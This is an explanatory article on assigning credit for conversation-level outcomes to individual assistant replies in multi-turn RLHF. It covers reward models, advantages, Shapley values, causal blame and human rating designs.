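# Assigning credit for conversation-level outcomes to individual assistant turns

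## Conversations, turns and the feedback used to train assistants

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that answers a user one message at a time. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further on feedback to make replies people judged good more probable and those judged bad less probable. When the feedback concerns a whole conversation, developers need a way to decide how much credit or blame each reply deserves. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, call this the credit assignment problem.

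Suppose a user wants help moving a website to a new host, and the assistant replies ten times. In the second reply, the assistant assumes the wrong database version without asking. Replies three to eight give clear instructions that all depend on that assumption. In the ninth, the assistant points out that the error messages look odd and recommends a backup before going further. The user continues without one, and the site breaks. In the tenth reply, the assistant apologises and offers a fix too late, and the user clicks thumbs-down.

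The developers now have one rating for ten replies. If training makes all ten less probable, it discourages the advice about the backup along with the mistake. Making only the tenth less probable would discourage an apology but not the mistake. The developers need the credit of each reply, which is roughly how much it changed the expected outcome compared with some other reply the assistant could have given.

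This is common for assistants that resolve support issues or help customers decide. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that success in such work often shows only after the conversation ends, while the most widely used training tools optimise a single reply.

### From preferences to a trained model

Those tools belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, usually one they have trained to imitate example answers. They collect people's preferences between replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Then they adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher with the reward model. For InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI largely reused for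 ChatGPT, the three steps used about 10,000 examples, 33,000 prompts and 31,000 prompts respectively.

In the second step, a labeller reads a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer a finer scale (an early Anthropic one had eight points, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other), but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice. The chosen reply has only been judged better than the other, and both may be wrong.

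To turn choices into numbers, developers assume that every reply has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one reply to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $s$ for the prompt, including any conversation before it, $a$ and $a'$ for two replies, and $\hat r$ for the score:

$$P(a \succ a' \mid s) = \sigma\big(\hat r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

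If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a probability of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for the prompt and reply. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(\hat r(s,a_c) - \hat r(s,a_r))$ over all the labelled pairs, where $a_c$ is the chosen reply and $a_r$ the rejected one. This raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's.

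The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores. Both replies answer the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score at that prompt would not change the fit. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether a score of 2 at the third turn of a conversation is worth more or less than a score of 2 at the eighth, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add scores across turns.

The third step changes the assistant itself. Researchers call the assistant a policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a rule, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that gives each possible reply a probability. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the parameters move according to

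$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient on the right makes reply $a$ more probable. The number $\Psi$ sets how far they move, and a negative $\Psi$ reverses the direction. In this notation, assigning credit within a conversation means choosing a $\Psi$ for each reply.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up with replies that score well and read badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

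$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Raw scores make $\Psi$ noisy because they vary a lot between samples. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected score for the prompt, reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. Both work on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces in sequence.

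Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the remaining reward at each token, and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20%, say) in the direction the feedback favours, that token stops contributing to the update.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the additional network. It samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Each reply's $\Psi$ is its score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and every token in the reply gets the same $\Psi$.

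Standard RLHF treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. The next prompt comes from a dataset, so the reply does not affect it. Lambert notes that multi-turn work can model a longer horizon.

### The conversation as a decision process

In a real conversation the reply does influence what comes next. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, and Jiang and colleagues describe this with nearly the same formalism, a Markov decision process. The state at turn $t$ is the whole transcript so far, ending with the user's latest message:

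$$s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $x$ stands for a user message and $a$ for a reply. The action $a_t$ is one complete reply, drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. The user then writes $x_{t+1}$, which joins the transcript, and the process repeats. The user's message is random from the developers' point of view, because one person may answer the assistant's vague instruction with a question while another may follow it and break something.

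Each turn has a reward $r_t$, which may be zero for most turns. Jiang and colleagues define an outcome-driven version in which the only nonzero reward comes with the outcome, for instance when the customer's issue is resolved or the customer buys something. In the website conversation, $r_1 = \dots = r_9 = 0$ and, if a thumbs-down counts as minus one, $r_{10} = -1$.

In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn work, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) conclude that the quality of a turn includes how it shapes later turns. For example, a clarifying question may contain no help itself but still bring out the constraint that everything else depends on.

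Five definitions make this precise. For a conversation with $T$ replies:

- The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward once for each turn of delay, so a reward $k$ turns away has weight $w_k = \gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 1$ delay makes no difference.
- The return is the sum of the rewards from turn $t$ to the end, with those weights: $G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$.
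- The Q-value, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return when the assistant gives reply $a$ to transcript $s$ at turn $t$ and the policy $\pi$ writes all the later replies: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s,a\,]$.
- The value is the expected return before the policy has chosen its reply, which is the average Q-value over the replies it might choose: $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}[\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,]$.
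- The advantage is the difference between the two: $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

The website case shows why all of these are needed. Here $\gamma = 1$, the reward is $-1$ for a bad ending and 0 otherwise, and the probabilities are invented but plausible. Before the second reply, 30% of possible continuations end badly, and the wrong assumption raises that to 80%. The fifth reply competently carries out a plan that is already likely to fail, and it leaves the probability of a bad ending unchanged. By the ninth turn, 90% of continuations end badly, and the advice about the backup lowers that to 70%.

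| Reply | Return in this conversation | Value before the reply | Q-value of the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, wrong assumption | −1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 5, competent instructions | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 9, advice to make a backup | −1 | −0.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

The return is the same in every row, while the advantage distinguishes the replies correctly. Discounting the return separates them only by position. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second reply, which caused the harm, has a return of about $-0.43$, and the tenth, the apology, has a return of $-1$. The harmful reply therefore gets less than half as much blame as the apology.

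Of these quantities, a log of the conversation contains only the return. Q-values and values are averages over possible continuations, nearly all of which never happened. The observed return is an unbiased estimate of a reply's Q-value if the same policy wrote the rest of the conversation, but it is a single sample, and in this example a return of $-1$ is likely after any of the three replies.

The superscript $\pi$ denotes the policy that chooses the assistant's later replies, so a reply's Q-value depends on how the assistant will continue. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that the quality of an action can change dramatically with the actions that follow it. For example, asking for the database version is a good second reply if the assistant will use the answer, and otherwise wastes the user's time.

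### Replies and tokens

The decision process above treats a reply as one indivisible choice, but a language model writes it token by token. If a reply consists of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its probability is a product:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi(w_j \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so an update to the reply is a sum of updates to its tokens. The learning problem can be framed in two ways. One gives the whole reply a single number and copies it to every token, as GRPO does. The other treats each token as an action, with the text so far as the state, and gives each token its own advantage, as PPO does using learned predictions.

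Papers use the words "action", "step" and "value" for both tokens and replies, which makes them easy to misread. Within a reply, the only randomness comes from the model's own choices, since the next state is the old text plus the new token. Between replies, the next state also depends on what the person writes. In standard RLHF, PPO trains a network to predict the score at the end of the current reply, because the episode stops there. This network is called a value function, but it assigns credit only among the tokens in a reply, not among replies.

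One could also run the token-level method over the entire conversation, treating every token of every reply as an action and giving one reward at the end. Jiang and colleagues consider this often impractical because training would have to wait for a user to answer between replies, and a single final reward would have to reach back through thousands of tokens. The problem of a single late reward also arises, on a smaller scale, within one reply. *DeepSeekMath* gives it as a reason for abandoning PPO's extra network, because the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train that network to predict accurately at every earlier token.

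### Training only the last reply

For years, developers usually trained on multi-turn data by converting it into single-turn data. Gao and colleagues describe how, given a conversation of $H$ exchanges, the developer treats everything up to the user's last message as one long prompt and optimises only the final reply. Their example is the original work on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which handled Anthropic's multi-turn dialogue data this way. DPO adjusts the policy directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Data collection often follows the same pattern, since according to Lambert, labellers normally give a preference only at the final prompt.

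The convention is attractive because it runs on existing software and needs no one to play the user during training. Real users are generally unavailable for that, and simulated ones are hard to build faithfully. It also does some good. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) took requests from a standard single-turn test and put up to seven related exchanges before each. A judge model then compared the tested model's answer with its answer to the request alone. A win rate below 50% means that the added conversation made answers worse overall. Answers given after a conversation won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for the small open model Qwen 3 8B.

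Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to the preference data of a version of Olmo 3 7B, another open model, raised its win rate from 35.0% to 41.2% and barely changed its scores on single-turn tests. Supervised fine-tuning on such conversations raised the win rate more, from 30.1% to 42.9%, but lowered scores by about five points on each of two single-turn tests, one of instruction following and one of knowledge.

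These gains came from better last replies. The synthetic conversations put the original prompt at the end, so that existing preference pairs still apply to it. In the test, too, another model wrote the earlier assistant messages in advance, and every request makes sense without them. A model could therefore score very well on it and still give second replies that make the tenth much worse. There is also little sign that other training makes up for this, at least in the recipes that developers publish, and the leading companies do not publish theirs in full. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that many open models pick up multi-turn instruction following implicitly, from mixed data, and Graf and colleagues still describe open recipes as mostly single-turn.

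In the website conversation, the convention would have a labeller compare two possible tenth replies, both of which come after the wrong assumption. Whichever reply the labeller prefers, the assumption is part of the prompt, so training does not correct it. The convention also trains the model on histories that some other policy wrote, while in use the model continues from its own earlier turns.

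Developers can train on more of the replies. When they train by imitation, they can include every assistant message in the objective, but then the model learns to imitate the wrong assumption as readily as the advice about the backup. Or they can unroll the conversation into ten examples, each ending at a different reply and omitting everything after it. The second reply then gets its own example and label. But the labeler sees the conversation only up to that reply, before anything has gone wrong, and may well prefer confident instructions to a question about database versions.

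## What it means for one reply to have caused an outcome

To choose well between confident instructions and a question about database versions, a labeller would have to know how the conversation would go after each of them. Credit is that comparison expressed as a number. It takes the state $s$, the reply $a$ that the assistant gave, a reference reply $a'$ that it could have given instead, and the policy $\pi$ that writes the rest of the assistant's side:

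$$C(a,a' \mid s,\pi) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')$$

Both expectations condition on the same transcript and assume the conversation continues in the same way after the reply, so any difference between them comes from the reply. If the reference reply is drawn at random from a distribution, the second term becomes an average over that distribution.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a general version of this definition. The credit assigned to a reply depends on the reference, how the conversation is continued, where it stops and how the outcome is scored, so "this reply deserves 0.3" is incomplete without all four. Researchers have often left them unspecified. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that most studies share an intuition about credit but differ on how to calculate it.

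The advantage is the special case in which the reference is the policy's own average reply. Averaging the contrast over references drawn from $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')\big] = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s) = A^\pi(s,a)$$

*DeltaTrace* (2026) uses this identity to test other credit measures. Under this test, a measure meant for training should recover the advantage when averaged over such references.

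### A clarifying question

Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. The assistant asks a clarifying question 25% of the time, and 80% of those conversations succeed. Otherwise it answers at once, and 40% of conversations succeed. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the value before the reply is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. Asking therefore has an advantage of $+0.3$, and answering at once has an advantage of $-0.1$.

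Training on these numbers makes the assistant ask questions more often, which shrinks the advantage of asking. Once the assistant asks 90% of the time, the value is 0.76, and the advantage is only $+0.04$ for a question and $-0.36$ for an immediate answer. The direct contrast between asking and answering stays at 0.4. An advantage near zero can therefore mean either that a reply makes little difference or that the assistant nearly always gives it.

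If the assistant that asks 25% of the time uses the user's clarification badly, so that only 30% of conversations succeed after a question, the value falls to 0.375. The question's advantage becomes $-0.075$, and the advantage of answering at once becomes $+0.025$. The question and the transcript before it haven't changed, but training would now discourage questions because the assistant handles the next turn poorly.

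One response is to let a better model write the continuation. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which concerns steps in mathematical reasoning, recommends computing advantages under a separate "prover" policy. In a toy task of finding a planted sequence, a mediocre policy trained with a stronger prover reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations. Here, a continuing model that makes good use of clarifications would restore the question's $+0.3$. However, the assistant would learn to ask before it learned to use the answers, so its users would be worse off for a while.

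The 25% in the example is high. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet typically answer directly more than 95% of the time. Labels based only on the current reply may contribute to this. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) reports better results from preferences that cover two turns than from standard single-turn labels.

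### Quality, prediction and blame

An excellent reply can have no credit. The 2023 survey describes a problem in which the first action determines the return, so every later action is optimal but contributes nothing, because any alternative would have done as well. The same applies to replies that come after the user has already got what they came for. Conversely, a mediocre reply has positive credit if the assistant usually does worse at that point.

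A reply can predict an outcome without causing it. The apology in the website conversation predicts a thumbs-down very well, because assistants apologise when things have gone wrong, but it did not break the site. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) addresses the same problem in counselling, where some behaviours go with good or bad outcomes only because of the circumstances in which counsellors use them. Conversation length is also weak evidence, because disengaged conversations end early by definition. A language-model judge can label one reply in a transcript as the one that mattered, but Zhang classes such labels as proxies unless someone has checked them against actual continuations.

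Blame in the everyday sense also depends on what the agent knew. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but we may not blame the doctor if he or she did not know it was dangerous for such patients. What the doctor should have known may matter more.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines separate numerical degrees of responsibility and blame. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is his expected responsibility given what he knew.

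Credit as defined above is closer to what Chockler and Halpern call blame than to what they call responsibility, because a Q-value averages over everything the transcript leaves open. Suppose the assistant recommends the same medicine in ten conversations with identical transcripts, and one user has an allergy that nobody has mentioned. Compared with a harmless reply, the recommendation gets the same credit in all ten conversations, an expected harm of one tenth. The choice of reference reply can account for what the assistant should have found out, since the recommendation may look poor compared with a reply that asks about allergies first. This credit is still not moral blame, which Chockler and Halpern say also requires considering intentions and the available alternatives.

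### The user as a second cause

The assistant writes only half of the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experimenter who assigns two people to a rude chatbot. One, a therapist, makes the conversation civil again. The other, an internet troll, replies with an insult, and the hostility escalates. The chatbot's policy and opening message are the same for both people, but their conversations are very different, and the reasons they differ may also affect whatever the experimenter measures afterwards.

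Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to separate the two sources. They treat everything outside the agent's control as the choices of an imaginary second player, which they call nature. In a conversation, most of nature's moves are the user's messages. The return then splits exactly:

$$G_1 = V^\pi(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(A_t + \gamma B_t\big)$$

$$B_t = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

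Here $A_t$, the advantage of the reply at turn $t$, represents the agent's skill. $B_t$ represents luck, which is how much better or worse the next state is than the average state after that reply.

In the clarifying-question example, suppose 80% of users answer the question usefully and 95% of their conversations succeed, while the other 20% refuse to answer and 20% of theirs succeed. The average success rate is still 80%. If the assistant asks, the user refuses and the conversation fails, then with $\gamma = 1$ the return of 0 is the starting value of 0.5, plus 0.3 for the question, minus 0.6 for the refusal, minus 0.2 for whatever happened afterwards. The question keeps its credit of $+0.3$ even though the conversation failed.

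The user's term measures a departure from how users typically respond to that reply, not the user's fault, so the assistant remains responsible for responses it provokes. If a curt version of the question made 60% of users refuse, the success rate after asking would drop from 80% to 50%, and that loss would count against the question. The split also depends on the user population, since more patient users would change all of these averages.

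Hindsight can help remove luck from the estimate. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the baseline using information from later in the episode. For example, if it turns out that the user had lost the account password, no reply could have solved the problem, so the failure is weak evidence about the quality of any reply. The method constrains this information to contain nothing about the agent's actions. Without this constraint, adjusting the baseline for a user's anger would excuse the reply that caused it.

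A different objection is that averages hide how a particular success came about. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a problem in which the first action selects one of two branches. On one branch, the agent's last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the other, a coin toss decides it, whatever the agent does. If the agent acts at random, both branches are worth 0.5, so the first action has an advantage of zero either way. Li, Lee and Bareinboim argue that the first action deserves more credit when the agent succeeds through its own choice than when it wins the toss. This is plausible as an account of a single success, but it matters less for improving the policy. Once the agent has learned the right last action, that branch is worth 1, and the advantage of choosing it becomes positive under the same definition.

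### One harm, two replies

Credit is harder to divide when more than one reply contributes to the outcome. In one conversation, the assistant's fourth reply tells the user to switch off nightly backups, and its seventh gives a command that wipes the database. The user loses the data only because the assistant gave both replies. In another, the fourth reply wrongly says that two medicines are safe to take together, and the seventh repeats it. The user takes them that evening and would have done so after reading either reply alone. Halpern describes the same two cases using a forest fire, which in one version starts only if there is both lightning and a dropped match, and in the other starts if there is either.

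An obvious test is to replace one reply with a harmless one, leave the other in place and see whether the harm disappears. If the harm counts as 1, this test gives the backup advice and the wiping command a blame of 1 each, for a total of twice the harm. It gives each of the two medical replies a blame of 0, which implies that nothing caused the harm. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) encounters the second problem with moving agents, when two of them close in on a third and together leave it no way out, but each has an individual score of zero.

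Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, avoid both results by considering every combination. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ replies, and let $v(S)$ be the outcome when only the replies in the subset $S$ are in place. The Shapley value of reply $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of reply $i$ is the average change it makes to the outcome when it joins, taken over every possible order of adding the replies. With two replies there are two orders. If the harm requires both replies, whichever joins second adds 1 and the other adds 0. If either reply is enough, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each reply joins first in one order and second in the other, so its average is one half in both cases.

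The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four of the following properties. The credits add up to the total, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Replies that contribute identically get the same credit, and a reply that never changes anything gets none. If two outcomes are added together, a reply's credit for the sum is the sum of its credits for each.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the reply. In an election won 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. Each voter's Shapley value would be 1/11.

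The advantage divides credit in yet another way, because it evaluates the replies one at a time and resamples the later ones from the policy. Suppose the assistant has a 10% chance of making each mistake, independently of the other. The last row of the table shows how much each reply raises the expected harm.

| Measure of blame | Backup advice (both needed) | Wiping command (both needed) | First medical reply (either enough) | Repeated medical reply (either enough) |
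|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one reply at a time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage, with the sign reversed | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |

In the database conversation, the expected harm starts at 0.01, rises to 0.1 after the backup advice and reaches 1 after the command. In the medical conversation, it starts at 0.19 and reaches 1 after the first mistake, so repeating the mistake adds zero. That is correct for this transcript, but developers still don't want an assistant to repeat dangerous advice. The assistant has to learn not to do so from conversations in which its earlier reply was sound.

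Shapley values give each reply one half in both cases, even though correcting either reply would have saved the database and preventing the medical harm required correcting both. They also ignore timing if $v$ records only the final result. If the user had taken the medicines straight after the fourth reply, the seventh would have caused nothing, but it would still get one half because it would have been sufficient alone. Chockler and Halpern address timing with an example in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives, and Billy's throw gets zero responsibility.

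### Shapley values in training

Using Shapley values requires deciding what to put in place of a missing reply. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works within a single reply, so its players are tokens, phrases or sentences. It replaces the missing pieces with blank spaces, has the reward model score what remains, and gives each piece its Shapley value as a reward at the point where the piece ends. Scoring every subset of $N$ pieces would take $2^N$ evaluations. *SCAR* reduces this to roughly $N^2$ by arranging the pieces in a hierarchy and adding or removing distant groups as blocks.

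On Anthropic's helpfulness data, SCAR achieved an average test reward of 7.31, compared with 6.93 when training used a single reward at the end. A judge model picked SCAR's replies over those of standard RLHF 56.3% of the time. The method assumes that a reward model can sensibly score text with parts missing, and it does not cover how to share credit between turns.

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to assign credit to individual turns in role-played negotiations and other social situations. To value a subset of one speaker's utterances, it rebuilds the dialogue from those utterances and the partner's responses, has two models continue it to the end, and averages the scores of two such continuations. It samples up to 200 subsets per dialogue and estimates each utterance's Shapley value by regression.

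On 14 difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, a small model trained this way scored 7.18 out of 10 for achieving its goal, against 6.68 for an earlier method that used a language model to divide the credit. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, the scores were 6.64 and 6.54, so the benefit may depend a good deal on the partner model.

The worked example in *SAVOIR* also shows that a simple rescaling can break the guarantees of Shapley values. Four utterances have Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the 3 points they contributed together. Feng and colleagues then rescale the values to run from 0 to 10, and they become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The credits no longer add up to the total, and the closing utterance, which helped slightly, now gets no credit.

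Other papers keep the Shapley name but drop the averaging. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), on teams of AI agents, introduces the Shapley value and then approximates it by masking one agent and measuring the drop in reward, which brings back the 1-and-1 and 0-and-0 results. Removing one agent at a time can still work better in practice. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared both approaches on agents that discuss a problem over several turns, and found that removal was better at identifying decisive contributions. Shapley-style credit shifted towards agents that repeatedly made bland remarks about integrating their peers' comments.

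Li, Lee and Bareinboim fill the gaps more carefully, replacing a removed action with one drawn from a baseline policy, which may be random, fixed or the current policy. They reuse the recorded events wherever the altered run is in the same state as the original. Their method learned faster than existing ones in small test problems. In conversation, though, the state is the transcript, so changing one reply changes every state after it. That would leave nothing to reuse, and each combination would need a newly generated continuation.

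### What experiments and logs can establish

All of these measures require knowing what would have happened after a different reply. Zhang proves two results about when that is possible. The first applies to experiments that restore the state just before a reply, then continue the conversation from both the actual reply and the reference. If both branches use the same continuing policy, stopping point, scoring and rules for randomness, the average difference between their outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Methods that train on paired continuations depend on this result.

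Restoring the state is hard because the state must include everything that affects what happens next. Feeding the old transcript back into the model restores the words but doesn't undo a half-finished database migration. Nobody can return a real person to the moment before they read a reply. A simulated user can start again from the same point, but the experiment then identifies credit only in conversations with that simulated user.

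Zhang's second result is that a log of texts and outcomes may not reveal even whether a reply helped or hurt. The proof uses one hidden variable. Let half the users be professionals and half beginners, with nothing in the text to distinguish them. The assistant somehow gives every professional a terse command and every beginner step-by-step instructions, and all the conversations succeed. The log contains two of the four combinations of user and reply. Here are two ways to fill in the others, with 1 for success:

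| | Professional, command | Professional, instructions | Beginner, command | Beginner, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 1 | unknown | unknown | 1 |
| World A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, the command works for everyone and the instructions work for half, so the contrast between command and instructions is $+0.5$. In world B, the contrast is $-0.5$. Both worlds produce the same log, so collecting more of it would not distinguish them.

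An assistant that sees only the transcript cannot sort users by a trait that the transcript does not reveal. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states that hidden confounding is absent if the agent chose each action using only recorded information, plus randomness unrelated to the world, such as a coin toss. Sampling from a language model fits this description fairly well. Zhang's counterexample does not apply if the log records the model's entire input, its version and its sampling settings, but it does apply if the assistant also used a saved memory of the user or a hidden instruction that the log omits, or if human support staff wrote some of the replies. Of 42 papers on credit assignment that Zhang had coded in full, only ten proposed a mechanism that explicitly deals with such missing information.

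Fresh and Shin are more pessimistic about logs, arguing that a transcript may not capture a person's engagement or changing beliefs, which influence both the next message and the outcome. This seems too strong for an automated assistant. In the causal chain they set out, the person's traits affect the assistant's next message through the conversation history, so holding the complete history fixed blocks that path.

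Holding the conversation history fixed is difficult in practice because almost every transcript is unique after a few turns, so the log rarely contains a second conversation with the same history and a different reply. Analysts have to group transcripts that look similar, and anything the grouping ignores can still affect both the reply and the outcome. The resulting errors can compound. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) shows that when hidden factors influence every decision, even a small influence can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

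The shortage is worse for rare replies. If an assistant asks a clarifying question in only a few per cent of ambiguous conversations, its logs contain little evidence about what such questions achieve. Developers can create that evidence by choosing randomly between candidate replies at a given turn and recording the odds. This makes the comparison fair without having to return any user to an earlier state. The experiment measures the average effect of the particular messages sent, across many users and transcripts. If the clarifying questions were also shorter and more polite than the direct answers, the experiment alone could not show how much of the difference in outcomes came from asking.

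## Rating single replies and rating whole conversations

Developers cannot run an experiment like that for every reply they train on. Most of their feedback comes from people who read transcripts, or from language models used in their place. What developers can learn about credit from those ratings depends on which part of the conversation the rater judges and how much of the rest the rater can see.

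### Ways to collect ratings

In one design, the annotator plays the user, sees two candidate replies after every message and picks one, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply. A conversation with ten assistant replies then gives ten comparisons, each between replies to the same transcript, which is the form of data that standard reward models are trained on. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers do this and justify every choice. Each choice took about a minute and a half, so ten would take about 15 minutes. If the candidates come from two different models, the transcript mixes the preferred replies from both, and neither model has to continue from its own rejected replies.

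The annotator can instead rate the conversation once, at the end, usually from 1 to 5, which gives a single number for all ten replies. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) lists several problems with such scales. People are better at comparing things than at placing them on an absolute scale, and the first system they rate can affect their later ratings. The pool of raters also changes over time, so developers usually have to get their older models rated again alongside each new one.

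Raters who compare two finished conversations don't need an absolute scale, but they give only one preference for twenty replies. Someone also has to hold both conversations first, though developers can reuse them in later comparisons, or save the human effort by letting a model talk to itself. Roller and colleagues found that these self-conversations gave similar results for most systems, but not all.

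Finally, an annotator can mark what went wrong in each reply of a finished conversation. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, developed yes-or-no labels for this, such as whether a reply contradicts an earlier one or ignores what the user just said. They compared these labels with three other designs on conversations of about 30 messages, half of them from a chatbot. They left out choices between two replies because those require two replies to the same history, and a finished conversation with a real person has only one.

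| Design | What ten replies yield | Median time per conversation for Finch and colleagues' annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies at every turn | Ten preferences | Not tested |
| Score for each reply | Ten scores per quality rated | 19.9 minutes |
| Faults and other behaviours marked in each reply | Ten sets of yes-or-no labels | 15.2 minutes |
| Rating of the whole conversation | One score per quality rated | 2.8 minutes |
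| Comparison of two finished conversations | One preference per quality, covering twenty replies | 4.4 minutes |

In the website conversation, an annotator would have to read to the end to identify the wrong database assumption as the reply that broke the site. But a list of faults does not measure their consequences. Ignoring the user once may be on the list and do no harm, and a confident false assumption may not be on it at all. Knowing that the site broke may also lead an annotator to blame advice that was reasonable given what the assistant knew at the time.

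Developers can collect ratings of both single replies and whole conversations. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations with text and images, annotators scored single turns on four qualities, then the whole conversation on five. Finally, they gave their preferences based on those scores.

### Which differences each design detects

Smith and colleagues compared the designs by measuring how well each distinguished similar chatbots. They used BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and three altered versions. One had no minimum reply length, one had 90 million parameters, and one had no fine-tuning on conversations. Workers exchanged six messages each with a chatbot and judged which they would prefer to talk to, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the full model won on preference.

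| Full model compared with | Choice at every turn | Comparison of finished conversations | Score for each reply | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No conversational fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

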